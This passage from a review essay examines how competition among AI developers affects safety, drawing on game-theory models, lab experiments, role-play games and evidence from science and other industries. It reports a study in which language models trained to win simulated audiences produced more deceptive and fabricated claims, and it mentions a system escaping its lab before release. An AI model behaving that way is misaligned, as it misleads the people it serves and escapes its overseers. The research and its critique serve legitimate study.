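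These results assume that both firms know the hazard and agree on the current state of safety. A firm that puts the hazard at 1 percent has no reason to pace itself, even if the true figure is 10 percent. On the other hand, the firms in this model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

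### A catastrophe that waiting cannot prevent

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* also describes two players who would share a disaster, but there the danger restrains nobody. Let *V* be the value of AGI, π the probability that it is safe, *D* each player's loss from a catastrophe and *I* the cost of deploying. The player who comes second gets a share *S* of the value. Whoever deploys first expects

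(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*,

and the other player expects

*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*.

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. The player prefers to lead whenever *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π).

For example, suppose that the winner takes everything (*S* = 0), AGI has a 50% chance of being safe, and AGI is worth 60. Deploying it lowers a player's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe lowers each player's payoff by 100. The expected payoff is −30 for leading and −50 for following, so the player deploys. If a catastrophe lowers payoffs by 1,000 instead, the expected payoffs are −480 and −500, and the player still deploys. The "suicide region" is the range of AGI values at which a player would rather lead than follow but expects to lose by leading. It runs from 20 to 120 in the first case and from 20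 to 1,020 in the second, so a worse catastrophe enlarges it.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys, which would be worth zero in this example, better than either −30 or −50. The result therefore depends on assuming that somebody will deploy now, with the same chance of disaster, whatever this player does. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that slows down may get its rival to slow down too, so the danger can differ between the firm's options and doesn't cancel out when they are compared.

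The paper on the suicide region draws a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence. A country that refrains from a first strike may keep the peace, so the damage a war would do counts only against striking, and more destructive weapons make a strike less attractive. The paper also discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Their players decide whether to begin a race, whereas the suicide region concerns a race already under way. This difference in timing can't fully explain why the results differ, because the firms that Fudenberg and Koh describe can also stop in the middle of a race. It matters more whether a developer's slowing down would change what its rivals do.

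If a player thinks its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, the size of the catastrophe matters again, but now a larger one encourages haste. A player who gives its own AGI a 60 percent chance of being safe, and its rival's only 40 percent, would estimate that deploying first cuts the risk of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. The worse the catastrophe would be, the stronger its reason to deploy first. A developer could therefore sincerely fear a catastrophe and race because of that fear, as long as it trusted itself more than its competitors.

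The two approaches make different predictions about a "warning shot", a limited disaster that convinces developers the danger is greater than they had thought. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a warning shot would do little to slow the race unless it led to new liability rules or prize sharing. Splitting the prize equally (*S* = 0.5) would remove the advantage of leading. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, learning that the hazard is 5 percent rather than 1 percent would make pacing possible without any new rule, and learning that it is 10 percent would rule out permanent racing.

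### What one lab gains by arriving earlier

Gan's three-lab model quantifies the incentive to hurry. Each lab picks a fixed share of its computing power to devote to capability research, so the labs do not respond to one another month by month. The danger still changes over time, rising with capability and the speed of progress and falling as safety research accumulates.

A lab that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25 percent of its expected value because its profits come sooner, and about 2.5 percent because it is more likely to win the commercial prize. It weighs this total of 2.75 percent against the extra risk. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the profits of all three, so two thirds of the expected loss from one lab's extra speed falls on the other two, and the lab ignores that part. The lab will therefore accept a month's delay only if the expected loss to all three together is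 at least 8.25 percent of one lab's value.

A rule that slowed all the labs equally would leave their odds of winning unchanged and reflect the whole loss. If the labs chose the rule to maximize their joint profit, they would accept a month's delay to avoid a 0.25 percent loss, a threshold 33 times lower.

In the 18-month race, which carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, each lab spends half its computing power on capability research. Under the 69-month common rule, each lab spends 0.06 percent on it, and the risk is 5.8 percent. The risk falls to 4.1 percent if the rule also requires every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of computing power. Spending 0.06 percent is enough to complete the research in 69 months only because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, growing about 2,900-fold over that period. If the rule could delay arrival by no more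 than a year, the risk would still be 47 percent.

Restraint by one lab reduces the risk only about a quarter as much as the common rule does. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals slow down only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 percent. With a smaller prize, the rivals would speed up when one lab slows down, if all the labs were nearly level.

Gan took the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan assumed the growth in computing power, the 5 percent safety share, the discount rate and the size of the prize relative to the labs' other value. Gan also assumed the 50 percent research share and fitted the strength of the contest to it.

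This limits what the breakdown of the causes can show. Discounting and the ignored losses account for only 0.75 of the 8.25 points. The other 7.5 are attributed to the contest as a remainder, whatever is needed to make the labs race as fast as Gan assumed. The breakdown also depends on which cause one removes first. Removing only the contest cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, while keeping the contest but making each lab count all the losses it causes cuts it to 33 percent. If the race took less than about 13 months at full speed, no contest, however strong, would make labs choose the 50 percent share.

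In the fitted contest, a lab one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, up from a third if all three were level. Researchers could use evidence on how much a year's lead is worth, which belongs to Link 1, to check whether 55 percent is too high or too low.

Gan also finds that safety audits do not slow the race if they leave labs free to choose their speed, and applies this to the White House accord of September 2026. If audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the racing labs would increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent of their computing power. The risk would still fall from 75 to about 54 percent, a large improvement, but the faster race would offset part of the benefit.

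The labs can make this switch easily because, in the model, they earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose nothing by taking all of their customers' computing power. Real companies would lose revenue, so they would probably speed up less. An audit that could block a release would also act as a speed limit.

### Whether it helps to know how rivals are doing

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams take at least as much risk when they know their capabilities as when they don't. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden progress makes restraint harder. The results differ because each team in the first model chooses only once, so it can use information about its rivals only to decide how much safety it must give up to win. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly, so they can also check whether a rival is still holding back and respond if it isn't.

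Fudenberg and Koh study secrecy by adding a delay between building a system and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead that its rival can never close. With the numbers used earlier, firms can keep pacing at a hazard of 3 percent a year only if the delay is shorter than about 16 months. At 5 percent, they have more to lose from a race, so they can keep pacing with a delay of up to about eight years. Outside evaluators who track research inside the labs could shorten the delay. This version of the model assumes that an undeployed system can't hurt anyone. If a system could escape from the lab before its release, secrecy would be more dangerous than it is in the model.

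Faster information can prolong a race, even when firms can respond to it. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a firm that stops can never restart and that its rival learns of the stop after a random delay. If news travels slowly enough, both firms may race forever, because neither can expect its rival to stop in response soon enough. But each firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. If news travels quickly, a firm then loses little by racing until the other stops first, and if both wait for that, neither stops.

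In the paper's illustration, racing would bring a disaster after one unit of time on average, say a year, and each firm sees only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. The firms can still agree to stop together if news about a rival takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, they race until disaster strikes. If it arrives faster than that, stopping first becomes worthwhile and the firms hold back again. The exact numbers matter less than the result that, where trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could make things worse.

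*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests another reversal. A leader that can verify that its rival is years from AGI can take its time, but a laggard that sees the leader about to finish may rush out an unsafe system to avoid losing everything. This argument is informal, since the paper's equations include no hidden information. It resembles the result of Armstrong and colleagues because in both, little time remains near a winner-take-all finish to reward a rival for holding back.

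The subject of the information also matters. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) considers a lab that has found proof of a dangerous capability. If the lab publishes a warning, defenders can protect themselves, for example by patching software. But a rival may conclude that the lab has pulled ahead, and speed up in response.

If labs warn only because they would suffer from an accident themselves, voluntary warnings reduce the risk of an accident, because a lab warns only when the protection outweighs the danger from a faster rival. Outside rewards for warnings can undo this benefit. In one numerical example, a moderate reward leads the rival to speed up after 61 percent of warnings, and the risk of an accident still falls slightly. With a larger reward, the rival speeds up after every warning, and the risk rises. If labs in the moderate-reward case can also report to defenders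 in confidence, the rival speeds up after about 8 percent of public warnings.

Ding assumes that the rival can still catch up, whereas an unbeatable lead would discourage it. The rival in this model also makes only one decision, so the lab can't offer to slow down in return. The rival therefore learns from a warning that a competitor is ahead, which is the news most likely to start a chase, but gets no assurance that the competitor is holding back. Monitoring is useful to Fudenberg and Koh's firms because it provides that assurance.

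Publishing research has a different effect from announcing progress. Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every lab publishes all its capability findings at once, so no lab can get ahead and win. Each lab's research also makes the technology arrive sooner for everyone and adds to the danger they all share, in the same proportion. The labs therefore slow down as much as they would under the common rule, without anyone enforcing it.

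The result holds only if labs publish everything immediately. A lab that publishes six months late has a six-month lead, and a lab that keeps some research private has a reason to rush that research. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too. The danger in the model is AI escaping human control. If published findings helped criminals or terrorists build weapons, openness would add a risk that the model doesn't include.

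### Whether fewer developers are safer

In Gan's model, as in most of the single-choice models, the risk of catastrophe rises with the number of competitors. With two racing labs, the risk is 53 percent and the period lasts about 28 months. With three it is 75 percent and 18 months, and with four or five it is 81 percent and less than 15 months. Each added lab gives the others one more competitor to win the prize from, and it reduces the share of the losses that any one lab bears.

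These figures assume that the total hazard stays the same if more labs do research at the same pace. If each lab adds its own hazard instead, having more labs can lead each one to do less research, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms, while in Gan's model each new lab brings its own computing power. The difference matters for policy because two labs that merge keep all their chips, which makes the fixed pool the better guide to a merger. Gan's comparison fits a lab that closes or never opens. Neither model supports the exception that Armstrong and colleagues found, in which extra teams lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking desperate chances. That exception depends on teams having unequal ability,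 and the labs in Gan's model are identical.

The number of firms seems less important given the suicide region. Two players are enough to create it, and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the catastrophe would cancel out in the same way with more players. If so, cutting the number of developers from ten to two would leave the basic problem in place, and only a single developer or a shared prize would remove it.

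*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* covers only two firms. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, partly addresses this limitation by comparing two competitors with a monopolist. When the competitors can immediately see each other stop, they push the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, but not beyond a definite limit. That limit can be close to the monopolist's stopping point. In an example where better technology lowers production costs, the monopolist stops at a level of 0.51 and the limit for competitors is 0.59.

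The argument for a ceiling extends to any number of firms. The first firm stops because it expects the second to see this and stop too, the second expects the same of the third, and so on to the last, which has no reason to continue alone. But this is more likely to fail with more firms, because every firm has to see the others stop and believe that they are willing to. A single developer that works in secret or refuses to stop could keep the rest racing.

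## Controlled experiments on racing and risk-taking

Many of these models depend on how one competitor responds when another speeds up, slows down or pulls ahead. Researchers can observe people making such choices for small sums of real money, but these choices don't harm anyone outside the experiment.

### A two-player AI race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival companies racing for "technological supremacy". In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so an average race would last nine rounds.

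The player with the most steps at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also earned both players 1 point each if they both played Safe, or 2 points each if they both played Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player got 0.6. A setback could wipe out everything a player had earned in the race, but only players who won or tied faced this risk. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had played Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

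A player who made the same choice in every round could expect to earn these points:

| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Both Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90 percent | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum risk of a setback is 10 percent, Unsafe earns more whatever the rival does, and two Unsafe players even do slightly better than two Safe ones. At 60 and 90 percent, the payoffs in the table form a stag hunt, because the best reply to Safe is Safe and the best reply to Unsafe is Unsafe. But players could also switch between Safe and Unsafe during a race. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins a nine-round race by half a step. Even at the 90 percent maximum, that move carries only a 10 percent chance of a setback and is worth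 about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe. Players therefore had an incentive to make one Unsafe move at every level of risk.

### How players responded to danger and to each other

Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions before collecting data, so they could not choose a hypothesis to fit the results. They expected players to choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. They also expected a player's general taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, players in both groups chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. At that rate, a winner had about a one-in-three chance of a setback in the 60 percent group and about a one-in-two chance in the 90 percent group, but this large difference seems to have had no effect on players'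 choices.

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, players chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. The comparison between this group and the 60 percent group is weak, however. Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group after seeing the earlier results, and ran it later. About 69 percent of its members were South African, compared with 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference in how often the two groups chose Unsafe was no longer statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

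The more interesting findings are exploratory, as the researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed. In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 players, a player was more likely to choose Unsafe if the rival had done so in the previous round. The estimated coefficient is 0.607, which makes the odds of an Unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high. For a player who would otherwise choose Unsafe half the time, this would raise the rate to about 65 percent.

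That estimate applies to players who had just played Safe, and its size depends on the statistical method. Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered a kind of analysis that allows some pairs to be more prone to unsafe play than others. In that kind of analysis, the odds are only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.057). A rival's last move may also have been a reply to the player's own earlier moves, so neither figure isolates the effect of one Unsafe choice on the next.

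Still, some copying of this kind is plausible, because people also copy each other in repeated prisoner's dilemmas without a race. Copying matters for Link 2 because the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can hold back together only if each responds to what the other does. Copying can also spread restraint, since a player whose rival had just played Safe was more likely to play Safe next.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe play is weaker, although the claim appears in the title of Fernández Domingos and Han's paper. When both players in a pair had just played Safe, being one step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and it loses significance if the analysis omits the player's first-round choice. Among players who had just played Unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed, with those further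 ahead somewhat more likely to play Unsafe again. A simpler analysis that does not estimate the effect separately for these groups finds no clear effect of position.

A player could get ahead in this game only by playing Unsafe more often than the rival, so the leaders include people who were inclined to play Unsafe from the start. The analysis has to separate that inclination from the effect of being in the lead. Assigning some players a head start at random would have solved this problem.

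### What the race experiment cannot compare

Fernández Domingos and Han varied only the danger. Every player had a rival and the same prize to win, so the study can't show whether people take more risks in a race than outside one. Some players would probably have chosen Unsafe without any race, because it paid more in every round. Testing the effect of rivalry would require another group that faced the same choice between speed and safety without a rival.

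The experiment also assumes Link 3. Its rules make the unsafe option faster, so players could not find a way to be both quick and careful.

The risk in the experiment was also private. A setback cost only the winner their earnings, whereas the catastrophes in most of the theoretical models destroy the value of every competitor. When the maximum risk is 90 percent, a player facing an Unsafe rival does best to stay half a step behind, because the loser can't suffer a setback. But a company could not escape a shared catastrophe by coming second. Shared risk might have made the volunteers more careful, because they hesitated to ruin somebody else, or less careful, because they reasoned that the rival would ruin them anyway.

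### Experiments that do vary the competition

Economists have run contests with different amounts of rivalry, though none of those described here is about safety. In *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, Spadoni and Potters (2018) let players take gambles that could raise their performance or make them fail. Some players faced one rival and others faced seven. In some contests the best performer was sure to win, while in others a better performance only improved the odds. Players were especially likely to take risks when they both had many rivals and knew that small differences in performance strongly affected their chance of winning. This fits Dafoe's view that the number of competitors is a poor measure of pressure unless one also knows how much extra effort improves a competitor's chances.

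In *Competition and Subsequent Risk-Taking Behaviour*, Filippin and Gioia (2017) varied how competitive a task was while keeping the financial incentives equivalent, then measured how much risk people took afterwards. People, especially men, were slightly more cautious after competing, but the effect was not statistically significant. This doesn't contradict Spadoni and Potters's result, because taking a risk after the contest could no longer help anyone win. It does suggest that competing doesn't make people generally reckless. If so, racing would make developers take risks mainly where the risks help them win.

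Some of the risk-taking in contests may have little to do with competition. In the experiment in *Gambling in risk-taking contests* (2024), players seemed to take risks partly for their own sake and to think only short-sightedly about their opponent's choices. Rewards for winning may even have crowded out some of this taste for gambling. Without a comparison group, a researcher could easily attribute to competition risks that people would have taken anyway.

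Experiments on patent races, in which players pay for research and the first to reach a target wins, give some support to the prediction that close rivals feel the most pressure. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* varied whether players started level, ahead or behind, and found that they invested most when they were tied, less when they led and least when they trailed. An earlier experiment, Zizzo's (2002) *Racing with uncertainty*, gave the theory less support. The gap between competitors mostly did not affect investment in the way a standard model predicted, and leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind. Tied players did invest more as they neared the finish, but Zizzo thought this might reflect a general tendency to invest more as one makes progress.

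The low investment by trailing players is compatible with the idea that laggards cut corners, because spending more and taking more risk are different ways to catch up. Research costs a trailing player money even if they lose, while an Unsafe move in the AI race cost nothing unless the player won or tied. A laggard may therefore do well to spend less and take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han, reviewing earlier tournament experiments, report that people often take greater risks when their chance of winning is low. The patent races are evidence about Link 2 because they measure how hard people try to win, but they don't measure safety.

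### Role-playing governments and AI companies

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising provides richer but much looser evidence. Teams act as the US and Chinese governments and as technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe 43 games they ran between 2020 and 2024. In each turn, a team can take two policy actions and divide its research capacity among projects, openly or in secret. The game usually ends when one or more teams deploy AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, and a dice roll helps decide whether that AI is safe.

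Most games had 8 to 12 players. The groups came from AI companies, insurers, think tanks, universities and training courses. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to do so.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in games where all research was public, the company teams "almost always" ended up racing each other. These teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but often gave it low priority in their own research until near the end, when they hurried to catch up or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team about to deploy its most advanced AI the chance to wait, but no team ever delayed because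 of imminent safety concerns. Some games included a pause at an earlier stage, which often prevented a disaster. In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, at least one team usually broke it.

Players who knew about the dangers still refused to wait, but this finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Players lose nothing when an imaginary world ends, and after several hours they may want to see how the story finishes. The teams also had set conditions for victory, and the designers deliberately let companies race ahead unless governments acted. Many players came because they were interested in AI risk, so they probably already knew the story of an AI race and may have acted it out.

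The findings are the recollections of three facilitators, who also helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and wrote the paper. They filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. They acknowledge that they may have pushed the games in certain directions, and they don't say how many games included a race. Above all, no group played a version without rivals. The exercise is useful for suggesting what might go wrong, such as companies promoting safety in public and postponing it in private, but it can't show how often this would happen outside a game.

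### Training AI models to win an audience

Market pressure might also affect the AI itself. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, one Qwen and one Llama, to win customers, votes or attention. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign speeches from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

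A model wrote two versions of a message about each item, and an audience of 20 simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the more popular version. In a variant of this method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, then checked messages about 1,024 new items per task for problems. The table gives the percentage of messages GPT-4o flagged before and after training with the audience's comments.

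| Problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales claims | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Disinformation in campaign speeches | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Populist language in campaign speeches | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

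Nine of the ten rates rose. The paper's most alarming figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of social media posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. The 14 percent increase in deceptive marketing that El and Zou report for Llama is about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The one rate that fell was Llama's disinformation on social media, which dropped by more than a quarter even though its posts became more popular.

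"Disinformation" is also a strong word for what the test measured, which was whether a message contained any number or quantitative claim missing from the source. That would catch an invented death toll, which did appear in one post, but it would also catch a harmless figure from general knowledge and miss a lie without numbers.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of by short biographies. The trained models again won more often. Misleading sales claims and populist language also rose again, by an average of 18 and 19 percent respectively. But disinformation in campaign speeches did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly, so the models could become more persuasive without every harmful behavior increasing.

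The trained Llama model was also somewhat more persuasive to human volunteers, who preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 56 percent of comparisons. But the volunteers, too, were choosing between texts on a screen, whereas real customers can return a product that isn't what the seller promised. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish invented facts.

It is less clear that competition caused the dishonesty. With the simpler training method, Qwen's misleading sales claims rose by 57 percent but its pitches became almost no more popular, so the extra deception can't have been a side effect of winning more sales. Further training of any kind might have made the model less careful about facts. El and Zou could have checked this by training another copy on pitches picked at random instead of by audience preference.

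Even if the audience's approval was the cause, the experiment tested pressure on a model, which differs from pressure on a company. The models had no rival that adapted to them and no budget to divide. Training made them more likely to write whatever the audience had preferred. A monopolist that wanted its customers to spend more could train a model the same way, so the experiment can't separate the effect of rivalry from that of the profit motive.

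A company, unlike the models in the experiment, can also decide what to train for and whether to test the result. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material, OpenAI's system rejected the job as unsafe, though it accepted the sales and social media tasks. The experiment does not show whether a close rival would make a company drop such a check. But it suggests that safety could decline without anyone deciding to reduce it, because a company that trains its models to please customers may need more safety effort to keep them as honest as before.

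## Statistics from science and other industries: when competition lowers safety or quality

Players in the experiments had only a few pounds at stake, while statistics from real workplaces cover decisions on which careers, profits and lives depended. But nobody assigned the competition in these workplaces at random, so researchers need another way to separate its effect from the effects of other factors.

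### The race to publish protein structures

The closest measured parallel to Links 2 and 3 comes from biology. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) studied scientists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets more credit than the second, so a team that expects rivals has to choose between careful work and quick work. The Protein Data Bank, a public archive, records when a team collected its X-ray data and when it deposited the finished structure. It also scores how well each structure fits the data, so the measure of quality does not depend on anyone's opinion.

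Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they predicted which proteins would attract rivals. Their statistical model used facts that scientists could know in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to estimate how often other papers would cite the finished structure. Hill and Stein call this estimate the protein's potential. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th, using up to 16,215 first-time structures from university and company labs.

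About 6 percent of the low-potential proteins ended in a documented race, in which a second team had deposited the same structure before the first team's became public. The share was almost 4 percentage points higher for high-potential proteins. Teams finished the high-potential proteins about two and a half months (11 percent) sooner, and their structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop that large would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to roughly the bottom quarter.

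Quality might be lower for important proteins because they are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which strongly predicts quality, shrank the difference by only about a tenth. A better check uses structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams that try to map as many different proteins as possible and publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures. If difficulty alone explained the difference, quality should fall as steeply in these groups as elsewhere. It fell by about 0.26 standard deviations from low-potential to high-potential proteins, compared with about 0.65 in other labs. The genomics groups also spent slightly longer on the important proteins, while other labs spent less time on them. Hill and Stein attribute the gap between the two kinds of lab, about 0.4 standard deviations in quality and four months in time spent, to competition.

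Teams in documented races finished about five months sooner than other teams, but the quality of their structures was practically the same, which fits less well with the claim that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and that documented races are a poor measure of this fear. Their survey supports this explanation, since structural biologists who imagined having a project of medium importance put the chance of a rival team at 57 percent, far above the share of real projects that end in a documented race.

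In an experiment within the survey, Hill and Stein asked some of the 309 biologists to imagine that another team was very probably working on the same project, and asked others to imagine that nobody else was. Those who imagined a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, but planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks. A survey of 8,237 researchers across several sciences found that the threat of a rival led those in every field to plan on finishing sooner, and those in most fields to plan fewer checks.

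These answers support Link 2 more strongly than Link 3. The scientists may have meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside, which would let them finish sooner without being less careful. They may also have planned to rush the same checks, which the survey could not detect.

The scientists were racing for a fairly modest prize. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that narrowly lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations. An earlier version (Hill and Stein, 2023) estimated that losing reduced a team's chance of publishing at all by 2.6 percent. A race can apparently reduce quality even when the runner-up keeps most of the reward.

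Later teams closed about three quarters of the quality gap, measured by the best version of each structure eventually deposited. But a better structure usually requires new crystals and a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeat work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, assuming $120,000 per structure.

### Garages that pass cars to keep their customers

In New York State, private garages test vehicle emissions and the state fixes the price, so a garage cannot attract drivers by charging less, but it can by passing cars that should fail. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010 and counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and garages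 also lost the repair business of those who left.

Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after adjustments for the car's model, age and mileage and for the neighborhood. About 7 percent of cars fail, so each new competitor eliminated roughly one failure in 80. The first competitor had about three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until about the sixth.

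Garages that are close together might also learn tricks from each other. To check this, Bennett and colleagues looked at fleet garages, which test only their own organization's vehicles and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages fell as the number of neighbors rose. This is a little puzzling, because a clean comparison group would have shown no change.

Comparing cars that were easier and harder to cheat on provides better evidence. A mechanic can fake a pass by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, but this also resets several self-checks, which the car completes only after more driving. The state allowed two incomplete self-checks in cars from model years 1996 to 2000 but only one in newer cars, so cheating was easier on the older cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had no measurable effect on the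 newer ones. Newer cars also have fewer faults to overlook, but that alone probably would not eliminate the effect.

New garages, 40 percent of which closed within a year, responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. They resemble the weak teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which take more risks because they otherwise have little chance of winning.

### Profit targets and poor profits

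Financial pressure can affect safety even without a race. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Workplace Injuries Are More Common When Companies Face Earnings Pressure*, studied American companies trying to meet stock analysts' profit forecasts. They matched official injury records with company accounts from 2002 to 2011, giving 35,350 annual workplace records from 868 companies. They focused on companies that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents a share, because these were the most likely to have strained to reach it.

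At these companies, about one employee in 24 suffered a recorded injury each year, compared with one in 27 at companies that missed the forecast or beat it comfortably. After adjusting for other differences, Caskey and Ozel found injury rates 5 to 15 percent higher. The extra injuries were associated with higher output per worker and with cuts to discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight. This fits Link 3, but companies do not report safety spending separately, so Caskey and Ozel had to infer that it was cut.

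Their method groups companies by their results, not by the pressure they were under. A company that strained to meet its forecast but just missed it is placed in the comparison group, which could hide part of the effect. On the other hand, an unusually busy quarter could both raise profits to the forecast and lead to more injuries, even if no manager decided to neglect safety.

Pressure to meet short-term earnings targets may affect safety more than the wish for profit does. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* describes a 2020 study in which workplaces became safer in the two years after private-equity firms took their companies off the stock market. The new owners also wanted profit, but the companies no longer had to meet analysts' forecasts, and the owners may have wanted a clean safety record to show future buyers.

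Companies with poor profits also seem to take less care. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines, especially the smaller ones, had more accidents and lesser incidents. This fits the insurance model described earlier, in which a firm takes less care when poor profits threaten its survival more than accidents do. However, the finding is only a correlation, and poor management might cause both low profits and accidents.

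More competition did not have the same effect as low profits. The United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, but federal regulators kept their power over safety. Airlines began to compete much harder. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, quotes Rose's finding that accident rates from 1978 to 1986 were close to the earlier trend or slightly below it.

A later analysis of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates the link between low profits and accidents. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*, an accident became 7 percent less likely for every 10 percent by which an airline's profits differed from its target, in either direction. Airlines far below target were therefore less likely to have an accident than those close to it, the opposite of what we would expect if lack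 of money were the main cause. The pattern looks more like the one Caskey and Ozel found, in which companies try hardest to meet a target that is just within reach. Dafoe's account of races similarly predicts the greatest pressure where a little extra effort could change the result.

### Hospitals that compete for patients

Competition can also save lives. Until 2006, local public agencies in England bargained with hospitals over prices, and doctors referred patients to the hospitals available. According to NBER's *Hospital Competition and Patient Outcomes*, a reform that year gave patients a choice of five hospitals and replaced bargaining with regulated prices, so hospitals could attract patients only by offering them something better.

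Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2010), in *Death by Market Power*, compared 162 hospitals before and after the reform. Patients' new freedom put little pressure on hospitals with no others nearby, and results improved more at hospitals with close competitors. Patients in more competitive areas became less likely to die and went home sooner, and their treatment cost no more. In one estimate, a 10-point rise in an index of market concentration increased the death rate after heart attacks by about 2.5 percent.

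This design removes the effect of any permanent difference between city and rural hospitals, but it cannot rule out some other change after 2006 that helped hospitals in crowded areas more. Because few people choose a hospital during a heart attack, the result makes sense only if competition for other patients improved care throughout the hospital.

An earlier English reform had the opposite result. In *Competition and Quality*, Burgess, Gossage and Propper examined the 1990s, when hospitals competed on price as well as quality, and found that competition appeared to make care worse, again measured by deaths after heart attacks. The different pricing rules are a plausible explanation, since the health service and the measure of quality were the same, though much else in medicine changed between the two periods.

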